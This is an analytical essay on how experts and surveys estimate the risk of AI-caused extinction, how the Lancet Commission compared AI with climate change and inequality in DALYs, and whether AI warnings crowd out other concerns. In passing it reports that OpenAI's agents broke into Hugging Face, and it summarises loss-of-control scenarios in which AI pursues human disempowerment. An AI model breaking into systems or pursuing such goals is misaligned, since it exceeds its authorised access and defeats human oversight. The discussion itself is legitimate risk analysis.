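The figures that dominated the news in September came from individuals. Evan Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports higher figures. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50%, without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there were no regulation or coordinated slowdown. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon but put no number on it, according to Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

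These estimates are even further apart when converted to annual risk. If the risk were the same every year, Hubinger's 10% would mean about 1% a year and Williams's 70% about 33% a year. Williams also attached a condition, which reporters can easily leave out.

These estimates are statements of belief. None of these people reported a measurement or calculation that others could check, and their experience of building AI doesn't give them experience of AI catastrophes. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that 10% within a decade did not seem unreasonable, but he also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it", as quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. The beliefs are still informative, because if the people who know a technology best are afraid of it, that is a good reason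 to investigate, and it refutes the claim that only outsiders worry.

Several people giving the same figure are not several independent pieces of evidence, however. Hubinger's 10% was already in the headlines when Hinton called that figure reasonable. In an extreme case, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put AI Impacts' question to 241 AI models from 33 developers. The median answer was 10%, and nine tenths of the answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than among human experts. The paper attributes this agreement largely to the models' training data, which probably included the published polls. People who work in the same few companies and read the same essays may influence one another similarly, though less completely.

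The most worried people were also easier to find. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, released interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, including Irving. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade acknowledges it approached people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and that safety teams are over-represented. The industry also had sceptics, including Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a cybersecurity researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council on frontier risks. He told reporters that the arguments for doom "just don't really hold water", according to CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), but he gave no probability, so he wouldn't appear in any list of P(doom)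 figures.

### How wording and selection affect the answers

AI Impacts' surveys avoid some of these problems, but the answers depend on how the questions are worded. In the 2024 survey, researchers on average expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but didn't expect it to be possible to automate every occupation until 2098. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together.

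The answers to the 2023 questions on extinction are similarly puzzling. Respondents asked about extinction or disempowerment from a loss of control over AI gave a median probability of 10%, while those asked about AI causing either outcome in any way gave 5%. Loss of control is only one of the ways AI might cause these outcomes, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Naming a specific cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

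The answer format can affect estimates even more than the question does. In a survey of American graduates that accompanied the 2022 tournament, people who answered in percentages put the chance of extinction from AI at a few per cent. Others, who saw examples of rare events such as death by lightning and answered in odds, gave a median below one in a million. Most of the graduates had presumably never considered the subject, and AI researchers are more used to probabilities, but some researchers who answered 5% may also have just meant "unlikely".

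Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises AI Impacts for asking about extinction at all, arguing that such questions promote the idea of an existential threat. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, answers several objections of this kind in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She says that half the respondents answered questions about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before they saw any mention of extinction. Different versions of the question produced medians of either 5% or 10%, which she takes as a sign that the result is robust. This supports the claim that the typical researcher gives a figure of several per cent, but it does not help anyone choose between 5% and 10%.

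A more common complaint is that worried people are more likely to reply. Of those AI Impacts contacted, 15% took part in 2023 and about 10% in 2024. Grace points out that the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. She adds that about 95% of those who began the survey finished it, so few can have quit because the questions about doom annoyed them. At most 10% of respondents had a particular interest in the effects of smarter-than-human machines. Her best evidence is that people who had thought about those effects "a little" or "very little" also gave a median estimate of 5%.

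This convincingly answers the charge that activists produced the result. But the option "very little" came with the example "I can't remember thinking about this", so some respondents who chose it may never have considered the question. Their estimates would avoid one kind of bias, but would hardly be expert knowledge.

In other surveys, selection does appear to matter. Before a public event on the subject at Harvard University, organisers put almost the same question to the audience. The average answer was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The paper names the self-selected audience as one likely reason, along with a change in the wording and more than two years of progress in AI. AI Impacts' sample, by contrast, may under-represent people with high estimates. AI Impacts believes it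 includes too few employees of the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less, and some of the highest personal estimates come from such employees.

### Whether the numbers are good enough for policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most thorough case against these numbers in *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024). They say a forecaster can justify a probability with past frequencies, a tested theory or personal judgement. Insurers work out the chance of a car crash from millions of earlier journeys, and astronomers use a tested theory to calculate an asteroid's path. For AI catastrophe there are no past cases and no such theory, so forecasters have only personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of judgements that others have no good reason to share.

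Superforecasters offer a possible way out, since their judgement has a record. But Narayanan and Kapoor reply that success on ordinary questions says little about skill with very rare events, because ordinary scoring hardly punishes mistakes about them. A common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast and what happens, counting an event as 1 and a non-event as 0. If a forecaster says *q* and the true probability is *p*, the average penalty for the error is

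(*q* − *p*)<sup>2</sup>

A forecaster who says 70% when the true probability is 60% loses 0.01 on average, while one who says 1% when it is 1 in 10,000 loses only about 0.0001, despite exaggerating a hundredfold. Someone could make the second mistake throughout a career and still have an excellent record. People who underestimate rare dangers also lose very little, so this arithmetic gives no reason to prefer the superforecasters' 0.4% to the experts' 3%, or the reverse.

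Grace accepts that the answers to her survey are rough guesses, but argues that they are useful because they disprove the common assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried. She also argues that policy always depends on guesses about the future. A government that decides to let companies carry on has in effect guessed that the danger is small, and she would rather hear the guesses of many informed people than leave that one unstated.

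Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that governments should choose measures that make sense whatever the probability is, such as better defences against cyberattacks and engineered viruses. People on both sides of the argument support such measures. But a ban on training more powerful systems would sacrifice a lot for little benefit if the risk is negligible, and would be well justified if it is 10%. Governments that refuse to estimate the risk still have to decide whether to impose a ban, and their decision then depends on which side has the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor would put it on those who want the restriction.

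The wide range of estimates matters less if every figure in it would justify the same action. A reader who commented on Hanania's article thought that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction called for very similar policies, because either would be far too high to accept. That argument applies to the estimates of most AI researchers in the surveys, but not to those of the sceptics in *Roots of Disagreement*, who gave 0.12% for the whole century, or of people like LeCun, who consider the danger close to zero. No survey has shown that these low estimates are wrong.

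## Measuring the three threats on one scale

To decide how much attention AI deserves compared with climate change or inequality, a government would need to know how much harm each could do and how likely that harm is. In October 2026 the Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health tried to measure all three in one unit, years of healthy life. Its list of 17 threats includes a version of each of Guterres's subjects: the malicious use of AI, climate change and income inequality.

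The medical journal *The Lancet* published the findings, and the Commission presented them in Berlin on 11 October. The co-chairs are Christopher Murray, director of the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington, and Natalia Kanem, former head of the UN Population Fund. News reports differ on the Commission's size. Infobae's *La humanidad todavía tiene capacidad de actuar* (2026) gives 35 members, and Correio do Estado's *Especialistas identificam 17 ameaças catastróficas à saúde humana* gives 37. The larger number probably includes the co-chairs, since Europa Press' *Las 17 amenazas catastróficas que decidirán la salud humana antes de 2100* (2026) mentions 35 experts plus the co-chairs.

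In Stanford Medicine's *Christopher Murray on the Global Burden of Disease* (2026), Murray says the project began when the pandemic, the climate and Russia's invasion of Ukraine were dominating the news, and he wondered whether those were really the three things to worry about. When IHME (2022) announced the Commission, its first list of threats included pandemics, climate change, conflict and obesity, but not AI. Murray says the commissioners nevertheless discussed AI from the beginning, and that it caused a lot of giggling.

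### How the Commission chose and measured the threats

The Commission's unit is the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, which is one year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. Dying 30 years early counts as 30 DALYs, and living for ten years with an illness that takes away a fifth of full health counts as two. Health researchers use DALYs because a count of deaths would miss conditions such as depression and back pain, which do great harm but kill few people directly.

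For each threat, the commissioners modelled plausible best and worst cases for 2025 to 2100 and took the difference between them. World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission* calls the result "cumulative expected amenable" DALYs. "Amenable" means that policy could prevent the loss, so each figure covers only the part of a threat's harm that depends on what people decide.

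The commissioners began with hundreds of candidates. According to Europa Press, a threat counted as catastrophic if it could cost at least one billion DALYs by 2100, if there were enough data to model it and if policy could make a real difference. Infobae reports that they left out heart disease and several cancers because these already receive substantial attention and money. They rejected asteroids and supervolcanoes as too unlikely and too hard to act on. According to CSIS's *Dr. Chris Murray, IHME*, they also considered mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might not recognise, but thought it too early to include.

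The Commission arranged the candidate threats in a pyramid with four levels. The top level contains only nuclear conflict and the malicious use of AI, which the paper calls "threats with the potential to lead to human extinction by 2100", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Nuclear war, AI-enabled bioweapons could wipe out humanity by 2100*. Climate change and income inequality are among the 15 "major catastrophic threats" on the second level. The third level covers other major risks, and the fourth covers the wider landscape of threats.

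The table gives the avoidable losses that Europa Press and Correio do Estado report. Its last column compares them with the 2.80 billion DALYs the world lost to all diseases and injuries in 2023, according to *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* (2025).

| Threat | Level of the pyramid | Avoidable loss, 2025–2100 (billion DALYs) | Time the world takes to lose as much at the 2023 rate |
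|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use of AI | Extinction potential | 10.4 | 3.7 years |
| Nuclear conflict | Extinction potential | 9.35 | 3.3 years |
| Obesity | Major catastrophic | 23.1 | 8.3 years |
| Low educational attainment | Major catastrophic | 16.1 | 5.8 years |
| Income inequality | Major catastrophic | 13.8 | 4.9 years |
| Climate change | Major catastrophic | 1.89 | 8 months |
| Collapse of health aid | Major catastrophic | 1.5 | 6 months |

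The Commission's threshold for "catastrophic", one billion DALYs over 75 years, is about half of one per cent of what the world would lose in that time at the 2023 rate. Smoking and high blood pressure both pass it. "Catastrophic" is therefore a much weaker word here than in the literature on existential risk, and the Commission's use of it for climate change and inequality does not show that either is closer to being existential.

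The low threshold also helps to explain why Murray seems to contradict his own Commission. In June, he told Stanford Medicine that climate change was serious but "not a catastrophic risk of the century", and four months later the Commission called it catastrophic. Murray was responding to young people's fears that the world will become too hot to survive in or run out of food. He said that neither seemed possible this century, which is more certain than the evidence allows, but he was clearly using "catastrophic" in a stronger sense than the Commission did.

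### What the AI figure includes

The Commission's label "malicious use" is too narrow because its paper also covers loss of control, which doesn't require a malicious person. This includes AI systems that form subgoals leading them to seek "human disempowerment or elimination", as quoted in Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity*. Infobae lists two other routes to disaster: engineered pathogens, and failures that spread through hospitals, utilities and security systems that rely on AI.

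These dangers need different remedies. Murray mentions tighter control over who can buy the ingredients for making DNA, and hospitals that can withstand an attack. He thinks it is much harder to get an AI system to pursue the goals people intend, a problem called alignment, because the companies working on it say they can't slow down while China competes with them. A government that knew only the figure of 10.4 billion could not tell how much of the loss each remedy would prevent.

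Some of the harm may also be counted twice. Common Dreams mentions autonomous nuclear weapons among the malicious uses of AI, and the paper's section on nuclear conflict includes the "AI deployment of nuclear weapons". The commissioners evidently noticed this problem in the case of disease, since their pandemic category excludes AI-enabled pandemics.

Murray takes extinction seriously mainly because of engineered pathogens. A germ that kills its hosts too quickly tends to die out, which limits how deadly natural epidemics become, but a terrorist wouldn't care whether the germ survived. This is a good reason to expect that an engineered pathogen could be worse than a natural one, but not that it would reach the isolated communities that RAND's researchers thought would outlast almost any epidemic. For nuclear war, the paper cites 22 weapon accidents and 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010.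 These are evidence that a war could start, but they don't show that it would kill everyone. The top of the pyramid is best read as a list of dangers that the commissioners would not rule out as causes of extinction.

Nobody has yet seen a malicious AI event on a global scale, so the commissioners asked specialists and superforecasters for estimates. Their estimates for AI catastrophes are not backed by a comparable record. CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100* reports that the paper acknowledges "wide divergence" among the forecasters, and contrasts the AI figure with the obesity figure, which is based on measurements of real people.

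### A worked example

A rough calculation, which is not the Commission's, shows how strongly the result for AI depends on the probability. If extinction has a probability *p*, and would cost each of *N* people *y* years of healthy life, the expected loss is

*p* × *N* × *y*

If extinction took 40 healthy years from each of 8.2 billion people, the total loss would be 328 billion years. The table multiplies that total by the 2022 forecasting tournament's two median probabilities of extinction caused by AI by 2100. It also shows the probability needed to match the Commission's figures for climate change and inequality.

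| Chance of extinction | Why this figure | Expected loss (billion healthy years) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | Superforecasters' median | 1.3 |
| About 0.6% | Breaks even with climate change | 1.89 |
| 3% | AI experts' median | 9.8 |
| About 4.2% | Breaks even with income inequality | 13.8 |

The superforecasters' median puts the loss from AI below the 1.89 billion years that the world would save by limiting warming to 1.8°C instead of 4.4°C. The experts' median puts it at about five times that amount. The two groups could agree completely about the climate and about how bad extinction would be, and still disagree about which danger causes the greater loss. Neither median puts AI above income inequality.

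Murray told Stanford Medicine that it probably doesn't matter whether the risk of extinction is 1%, 5% or 10%, because any of these is a reason to take AI seriously. He is right about whether AI belongs on the list, since in this example a 0.3% chance is enough to reach one billion years. But the size of the risk matters a great deal when comparing AI with other threats. At 1%, the expected loss from AI is less than a quarter of the loss from inequality, and at 10% it is larger than that from obesity.

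If extinction accounted for all of the Commission's 10.4 billion DALYs, preventing that loss would mean removing an extinction risk of about 3%, with the example as a rough guide. The Commission's actual model presumably also includes smaller disasters, in which case it assumes a lower chance of extinction.

### What the example hides

The AI figures are not directly comparable with the climate figure, because they count the whole expected loss, as if governments could reduce the risk to zero, while the climate figure is the difference between two levels of warming. If the best possible policy removed only half the AI risk, the benefit would be about 4.9 billion years on the experts' estimate and 0.7 billion on the superforecasters'.

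The climate figure assumes a rise of 4.4°C, the IPCC's best estimate for the end of the century under its highest emissions scenario. Burgess and his colleagues considered scenarios of this kind implausible. Projected warming under current policies is 2.7 or 2.8°C. If harm rose in proportion to warming, lowering that to 1.8°C would save about 0.7 billion years, which is below the Commission's threshold. The break-even probability for AI would then fall to about 0.2%.

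But Europa Press says the 1.89 billion covers only direct harms that researchers can measure now, such as those from extreme heat and air pollution. Infobae lists drought, lost harvests and displacement among the effects the Commission could not fully quantify. The figure also excludes any chance that civilisation collapses.

The forecasts in the example cover extinction from AI by any route, not just malicious use, but the Commission's category also includes loss of control, which reduces the mismatch. The example also leaves out disasters that people survive, and this matters more. The superforecasters gave a 2.1% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity, and extinction accounts for 0.4 points of that. If the remaining 1.7% is treated as the chance that 820 million people die and lose 40 years each, it adds almost 0.6 billion years to the expected loss. That brings the superforecasters'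 total to about 1.9 billion, almost exactly the climate figure. The same adjustment raises the experts' total to about 12.8 billion.

Even the 40-year assumption is open to question. The Commission estimates that preventing nuclear conflict would save 133 million lives and avert 9.35 billion DALYs, about 70 per death. Some of those DALYs probably come from illness and injury among survivors, and the usual method also counts the years lost to an early death against a very long ideal lifespan. With 70 years per person instead of 40, AI would break even with climate change at about 0.3%.

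Future generations are the largest omission. DALYs measure the health that living people lose, so they exclude people who are never born. If Bostrom's 10<sup>16</sup> possible future lives each counted for 40 years, even a one in a hundred million chance of extinction would mean an expected loss of four billion years, more than twice the climate figure. Anyone who accepts that reasoning hardly needs the rest of the calculation, but they would also have to apply it to climate change, because the risk Ord assigns to climate change is far higher than one in a hundred million.

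A literal count of DALYs would also treat the end of disease and injury as a benefit of extinction. If humanity died out in 2030, the world would avoid nearly 200 billion DALYs by 2100 at the present rate, and subtracting them would cancel more than half of the loss in the example. No sensible analyst would do this, but the absurd result shows that DALYs are a unit for comparing the health of populations that continue to exist.

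### The case for a common measure

Governments already choose between these threats whenever they set a budget, usually without comparing them. *The Lancet*'s editorial says the aim is to "catalyse" action, not to rank threats. Ibrahim Abubakar, a commissioner and epidemiologist at University College London, says in UNN's *AI and nuclear conflict named as threats to human extinction by 2100* that the purpose is to show policymakers how much they could change, not to scare people.

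A common unit can also correct for a bias toward threats that are in the news. Low educational attainment rarely appears on lists of global threats, yet the Commission puts its avoidable cost at more than eight times that of climate change. Anyone who doubts that ratio has to say which part of the estimate is wrong, while a speech that calls several things existential threats contains no claim as specific to dispute.

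*Why public health needs to engage with Existential Risk Studies* argues that health researchers have largely ignored unlikely but extreme dangers, despite the harm these would do to people's health. If the Commission had accepted only threats with long statistical records, it would have left out AI and perhaps nuclear war. That would in effect have set their estimated losses at zero, which is also a guess and probably a worse one.

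### The case against it

The most serious objection is that the Commission did not treat speculative harms consistently. It relied on forecasters to count AI dangers that have never happened, but for climate change it counted mainly what researchers can measure and left out wars and failing governments. Because the AI estimate includes the worst cases and the climate estimate mostly excludes them, the fact that AI's figure is more than five times as large doesn't show that AI is more dangerous. The Commission could have asked forecasters about a climate collapse too, or published AI's measured harm so far, which would be tiny.

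An average also means something different for heat deaths than for extinction. People will die of heat in most years of this century, so researchers can check the projections as they go. Nobody will ever observe the expected loss from extinction, because either hundreds of billions of years will be lost or the event won't happen. Murray acknowledges the difference in NDTV's *Lancet Identifies 17 Global Threats To Human Health, Urges Governments To Act*, saying that some threats are already a burden and others are dangerous "if they materialize". The published figures don't show this difference. Obesity's 23.1 billion and AI's 10.4 billion have the same number of digits, so a reader could easily think them equally reliable.

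Europa Press compares the avoidable burden of income inequality to 25 COVID-19 pandemics. As with losses from climate disasters, though, much of that harm may come from poverty itself rather than the gap between rich and poor. CSIS's account of Murray's interview describes this factor as "inequality and low economic growth", which is broader than the final label. If slow growth explains much of the loss, redistributing income within a country might save fewer lives than one would expect from the figure. The 17 threats also overlap. A woman with little schooling who develops high blood pressure could be counted under several of them, so adding the figures together would exaggerate the total.

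DALYs measure health, so they miss some of the losses that make people call a threat existential, such as the loss of a way of life or of humanity's potential. If Tuvalu's roughly 10,000 people all moved abroad and stayed well, the loss of their homeland would add almost nothing to the DALY total. A permanent dictatorship run by AI would also add nothing if people stayed healthy.

It doesn't include costs either. Limiting warming to 1.8°C would require rebuilding much of the world's energy system, while screening orders for synthetic DNA is comparatively cheap. A measure with a smaller benefit can be a better use of money if it costs much less. The summit's organisers promise "a new framework for prioritizing action", but nobody can set priorities from the reported figures without estimating each measure's cost.

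These objections count against ranking the threats by their DALYs, but the unit can still be useful. For obesity or air pollution, where the evidence is of a similar kind, the comparison is useful as it stands. For AI, a range would reflect the uncertainty better than a single figure, because forecasters still differed more than a hundredfold after weeks of hearing each other's arguments. The Commission plans a regularly updated monitor of the threats, which could show the range of forecasts and separate measured harm from expert judgement.

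## Whether AI warnings crowd out other concerns, and whom they serve

The Lancet Commission measured each threat separately, but many critics of AI warnings worry that attention to one danger comes at the expense of another. One version of this distraction claim is that talk of extinction makes people care less about the harm AI already does, such as biased decisions, fake images and lost jobs. A second version is that it draws attention away from climate change. Critics often add a third claim, that AI companies benefit from the warnings. Any of the three could be true while the others are false. Researchers have tested the first directly, but they have only comparable cases for the second, and most claims about the third are inferences.

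### Extinction warnings and present harms

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", as quoted in *Big bang, low bar*. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the editors' fear that such talk draws attention away from present risks.

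Three online experiments in 2024 involved 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. One group read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in topic but not in style.

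Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how great their impact would be. The table shows how the headlines about existential risk affected the main ratings. The last column adjusts for the number of tests the researchers ran, because running many would produce some apparent effects by chance.

| Rating | Experiment | Effect | Strength of evidence |
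|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | First | +0.28 | Strong |
| The same | Third | +0.25 | Strong |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | First | +0.18 | Strong |
| The same | Third | +0.12 | Weak |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | Second | −0.42 | Borderline |
| The same | Third | +0.11 | None |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | Second | +0.36 | Weak |
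| The same | Third | +0.07 | None |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce their concern about anything else. In every group of the third experiment, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and that immediate harm was more likely.

The fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment is the only sign of distraction. The third experiment deserves more weight because it was larger and each participant rated every statement instead of one of each kind. Calculations from its published figures suggest that the result would be hard to reconcile with a true fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale. But it included no British participants, so it can't rule out an effect that occurs only in Britain.

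The experiments have other limits. People read five headlines and answered straight away, which is very different from hearing about extinction for months. They could also rate every danger highly, whereas a newspaper editor or a parliamentary committee has to choose which dangers to focus on. Hoes drew a careful conclusion in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present ones.

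*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on people's tendency to treat AI as human, similarly treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but says they do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make well-documented harms less visible. Nobody has yet measured that effect the way Hoes and Gilardi measured opinions.

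Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, defends the version of the claim that concerns institutions. She argues that, whatever executives believe, talk of existential risk gives them a convenient way to avoid dealing with known harms. She finds it suspicious that Amodei, Altman and Musk issued their warnings just as Americans of different political views were uniting against data centres and AI in classrooms.

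The timing has another explanation, since OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July and Coxon had resigned only days earlier. Lennard's own example also weakens her argument, because opposition to data centres grew during three years in which AI executives talked publicly about extinction. That talk can't have been a very effective distraction. Similarly, most of the European Union's AI Act deals with current uses of AI, such as software that sorts job applicants, even though legislators completed it after the 2023 statement on extinction. Lennard could reply that without the warnings there would have been more opposition and stricter laws, but nobody can check that.

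Warnings about extinction may also have less influence than either side assumes. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that these warnings have not led to sustained public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't picture themselves in the scenario. They report that concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. Several of these researchers work for organisations that campaign on AI, so they have an interest in which message works, but their finding agrees with the ratings in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments. If they are right, people who want the public to act on extinction risk have the most reason to object to talk of extinction.

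### The finite pool of worry

The idea that climate change and AI compete for concern is an example of what psychologists call the finite pool of worry. This hypothesis holds that people have limited emotional resources, so when they worry more about one threat they should worry less about others. Climate Institute's *There’s been a shift in how we think about climate change* credits the term to the psychologist Elke Weber in 2006, although she had written about changing levels of environmental concern in the 1990s. Studies after the 2008 financial crisis seemed to support the hypothesis, because people who were worried about the economy became more doubtful that climate change was real or serious.

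The COVID-19 pandemic was a tougher test. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, surveyed the same 1,858 people in the United Kingdom in April 2019 and again in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. On three of four measures, participants considered climate change as serious as before. On the fourth, its seriousness for their own families, the average fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Participants were also very slightly more convinced that climate change was real. When asked which was the bigger threat to the world's future, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose COVID-19.

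The researchers also counted words in about 124 million British tweets. The share that contained "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% in its first six months, although people remained as worried about the climate as before.

*Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) found the same pattern and suggested that attention is finite even if worry is not. In an earlier version of the work, attention to terrorism also fell while worry did not.

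Evensen and colleagues acknowledge that school strikes for the climate, Australian wildfires and a new British law on emissions, which also came between their surveys, might have raised concern enough to hide a fall caused by the pandemic. They doubt it, because the pandemic affected people's lives far more directly, and they suggest that climate change has become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry. However, *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people, mentions evidence that worry about the climate did fall during the pandemic and that it falls during armed conflicts.

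The affect-generalisation hypothesis, which *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* contrasts with the finite pool, predicts the opposite effect, that worry about one danger spreads to others. People who fear the future because of AI might then worry more about the climate too. The rise in concern about AI's immediate harms in Hoes and Gilardi's first experiment would fit this, though those harms are much more closely related to extinction caused by AI than global warming is.

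No published study appears to have measured whether AI warnings change people's concern about climate change. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants how important other societal issues were, but did not report the results in their article. Their data are public, so if climate change was among those issues, other researchers may be able to check whether the warnings affected concern about it.

Without such a study, people infer the effect of AI warnings from the pandemic. If COVID-19 kept people in their homes without making them less worried about the climate, alarming news stories about AI probably won't either. But an AI that killed everyone would make climate change irrelevant, which COVID-19 did not threaten to do. People might therefore reason that climate change is no longer the priority, even if they are able to worry about both.

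Most people don't seem to reason like that. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* describes five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China. The median American participant put the chance of human extinction this century at 5%, and participants wanted society to spend much more on preventing it. But they thought the chance would have to be around 30% before preventing extinction became the highest priority. Philosophers who follow Bostrom would make it the highest priority at a far lower probability.

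### Climate change and AI in 2026

Polls don't show that concern about the climate collapsed as AI became more prominent. The Lloyd's Register Foundation World Risk Poll, which covers much of the world, found that more than two thirds of people saw climate change as a threat in 2019, and a similar share did in 2021 and 2023. In March 2026, Gallup found that 44% of Americans worried about climate change "a great deal", close to that poll's highest figure, according to Cymposium (2026). Both polls predate the September warnings.

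AI also started far behind climate change in public perceptions of extinction risk. For *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024), Rethink Priorities asked British adults to name the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next century, without suggesting any. Of the respondents, 58% mentioned climate change, 42% nuclear or similar weapons, and only 9% AI, about the same share as natural disasters.

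Kamenetz's March 2026 essay, *The most important thing we're not talking about*, reports that news coverage of climate change has roughly halved since 2023. The American television networks ABC, CBS and NBC together gave it 8 hours and 25 minutes in 2025, their third annual cut in a row. The decline began around the same time as the AI boom, but Kamenetz lists many other causes, including a war in Iran, economic trouble, government hostility to climate science and job cuts at the *Washington Post*. A correlation over three years can't separate the effect of AI from these other causes. Coverage also fell before the most intense period of AI warnings.

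The warnings reached a very large audience in September. Fortune (2026) reports that Coxon's resignation post received more than 100 million views within days. A very similar post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, had received 6.1 million.

Some writers make the reverse complaint, that climate change crowds out AI. The Spectator Australia's *AI, not climate change, is the greatest threat to mankind* (2026) contrasts 156 articles about hosepipe bans with a few paragraphs about a Russian drone that used an onboard chip to choose its target and killed three civilians. The author calls this count unscientific. In *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?*, Chatonsky (2026) points out that over forty years governments have built the IPCC, the Paris Agreement and compulsory climate reporting for companies, but very little for AI. Both complaints can be correct, because AI may take up more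 of this month's news while climate change still receives far more money and staff.

In an article later published by The Star as *The big threat has been climate change. Now comes AI* (2026), Chico Harlan of the New York Times contrasted Toby Ord's view that AI is the bigger danger to humanity's survival with Leah Stokes's view that climate change is already killing people. He wrote it during the week of the General Assembly, when some people feared that leaders would neglect global warming even as it got worse. Stokes, who had written a week earlier that AI was taking up everyone's attention, cited the summer's deadly heatwaves in Europe and a catastrophic ice collapse in Nepal.

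Ord and Stokes don't contradict each other, because he was comparing threats to humanity's future and she was comparing the harm happening now. They would disagree only over how to divide money and political effort between AI and climate change, which depends on what governments could achieve on each. Stokes could add to her remark about deaths that, as Harlan explains, people already know how to cut emissions, with solar power and electric cars for instance, while nobody has a proven way to keep control of a system that can improve itself. Ord's supporters could reply that the lack of a proven method is why AI needs more research.

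Harlan's example of AI competing with climate change for attention is that week's meeting between President Trump and China's President Xi Jinping. He expected them to discuss AI safety but not the climate, even though their countries emit the most greenhouse gases. But Trump calls climate change a hoax, so it would probably have been missing from the agenda even if nobody had warned about AI, and its absence doesn't by itself show that AI displaced it.

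Discussing AI can also draw attention to the climate. Murat Kurum, the Turkish environment minister who was due to preside over the UN climate conference in November, said in September that its agenda would include AI's growing use of energy. In *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and four other academics (2026) have since called claims of an imminent AI apocalypse spurious. They argue that the reckless expansion of computing in the race to build artificial general intelligence is a bigger threat. According to the International Energy Agency's figures, that expansion now adds little to global warming, so their ranking of the two threats relies more on their doubts about the apocalypse than on AI's current emissions.

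Not all writers on climate change dismiss the AI warnings. Bhattacharya and Bera write a fortnightly climate newsletter for the Indian newspaper Mint, which ran under a headline saying they fear climate change more than an AI apocalypse. They call estimates of a 10–25% chance of catastrophe unscientific, but accept that such odds would be high and that people should take them seriously.

The American environmentalist McKibben, who wrote one of the first popular books on global warming, goes further in an essay from October. He still considers the greenhouse effect by far the biggest threat to the world, yet he wants to "pull the plug" on AI. His reasons include its pollution, its use of clean power that could be replacing fossil fuels, the loss of jobs and the chance that it kills most or all of humanity. His main subject is the loss of meaning. He thinks people define themselves by struggling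 against their limits, and that a machine that removes those limits makes the struggle pointless. He also rejects the argument that AI is needed to address climate change, since people invented solar panels, wind turbines and batteries without it and the remaining obstacles are mostly political.

McKibben's essay is a small example of what Sisco and colleagues found. AI has not made him less worried about the climate, but it did take up an edition of his climate newsletter. He calls the essay a digression and promises to return to his usual subject.

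### How companies might benefit from the warnings

People who suspect a commercial motive describe at least three benefits.

The first is advertising. Saying that a product could destroy the world implies that it is extremely powerful, and investors and customers may remember the power and discount the danger. Salon's *Are we in the AI end times?* (2026) suggests that the rhetoric may have more to do with supporting the stock market than with how useful AI is. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Ball regards the idea that AI could destroy humanity as a story imposed by the industry.

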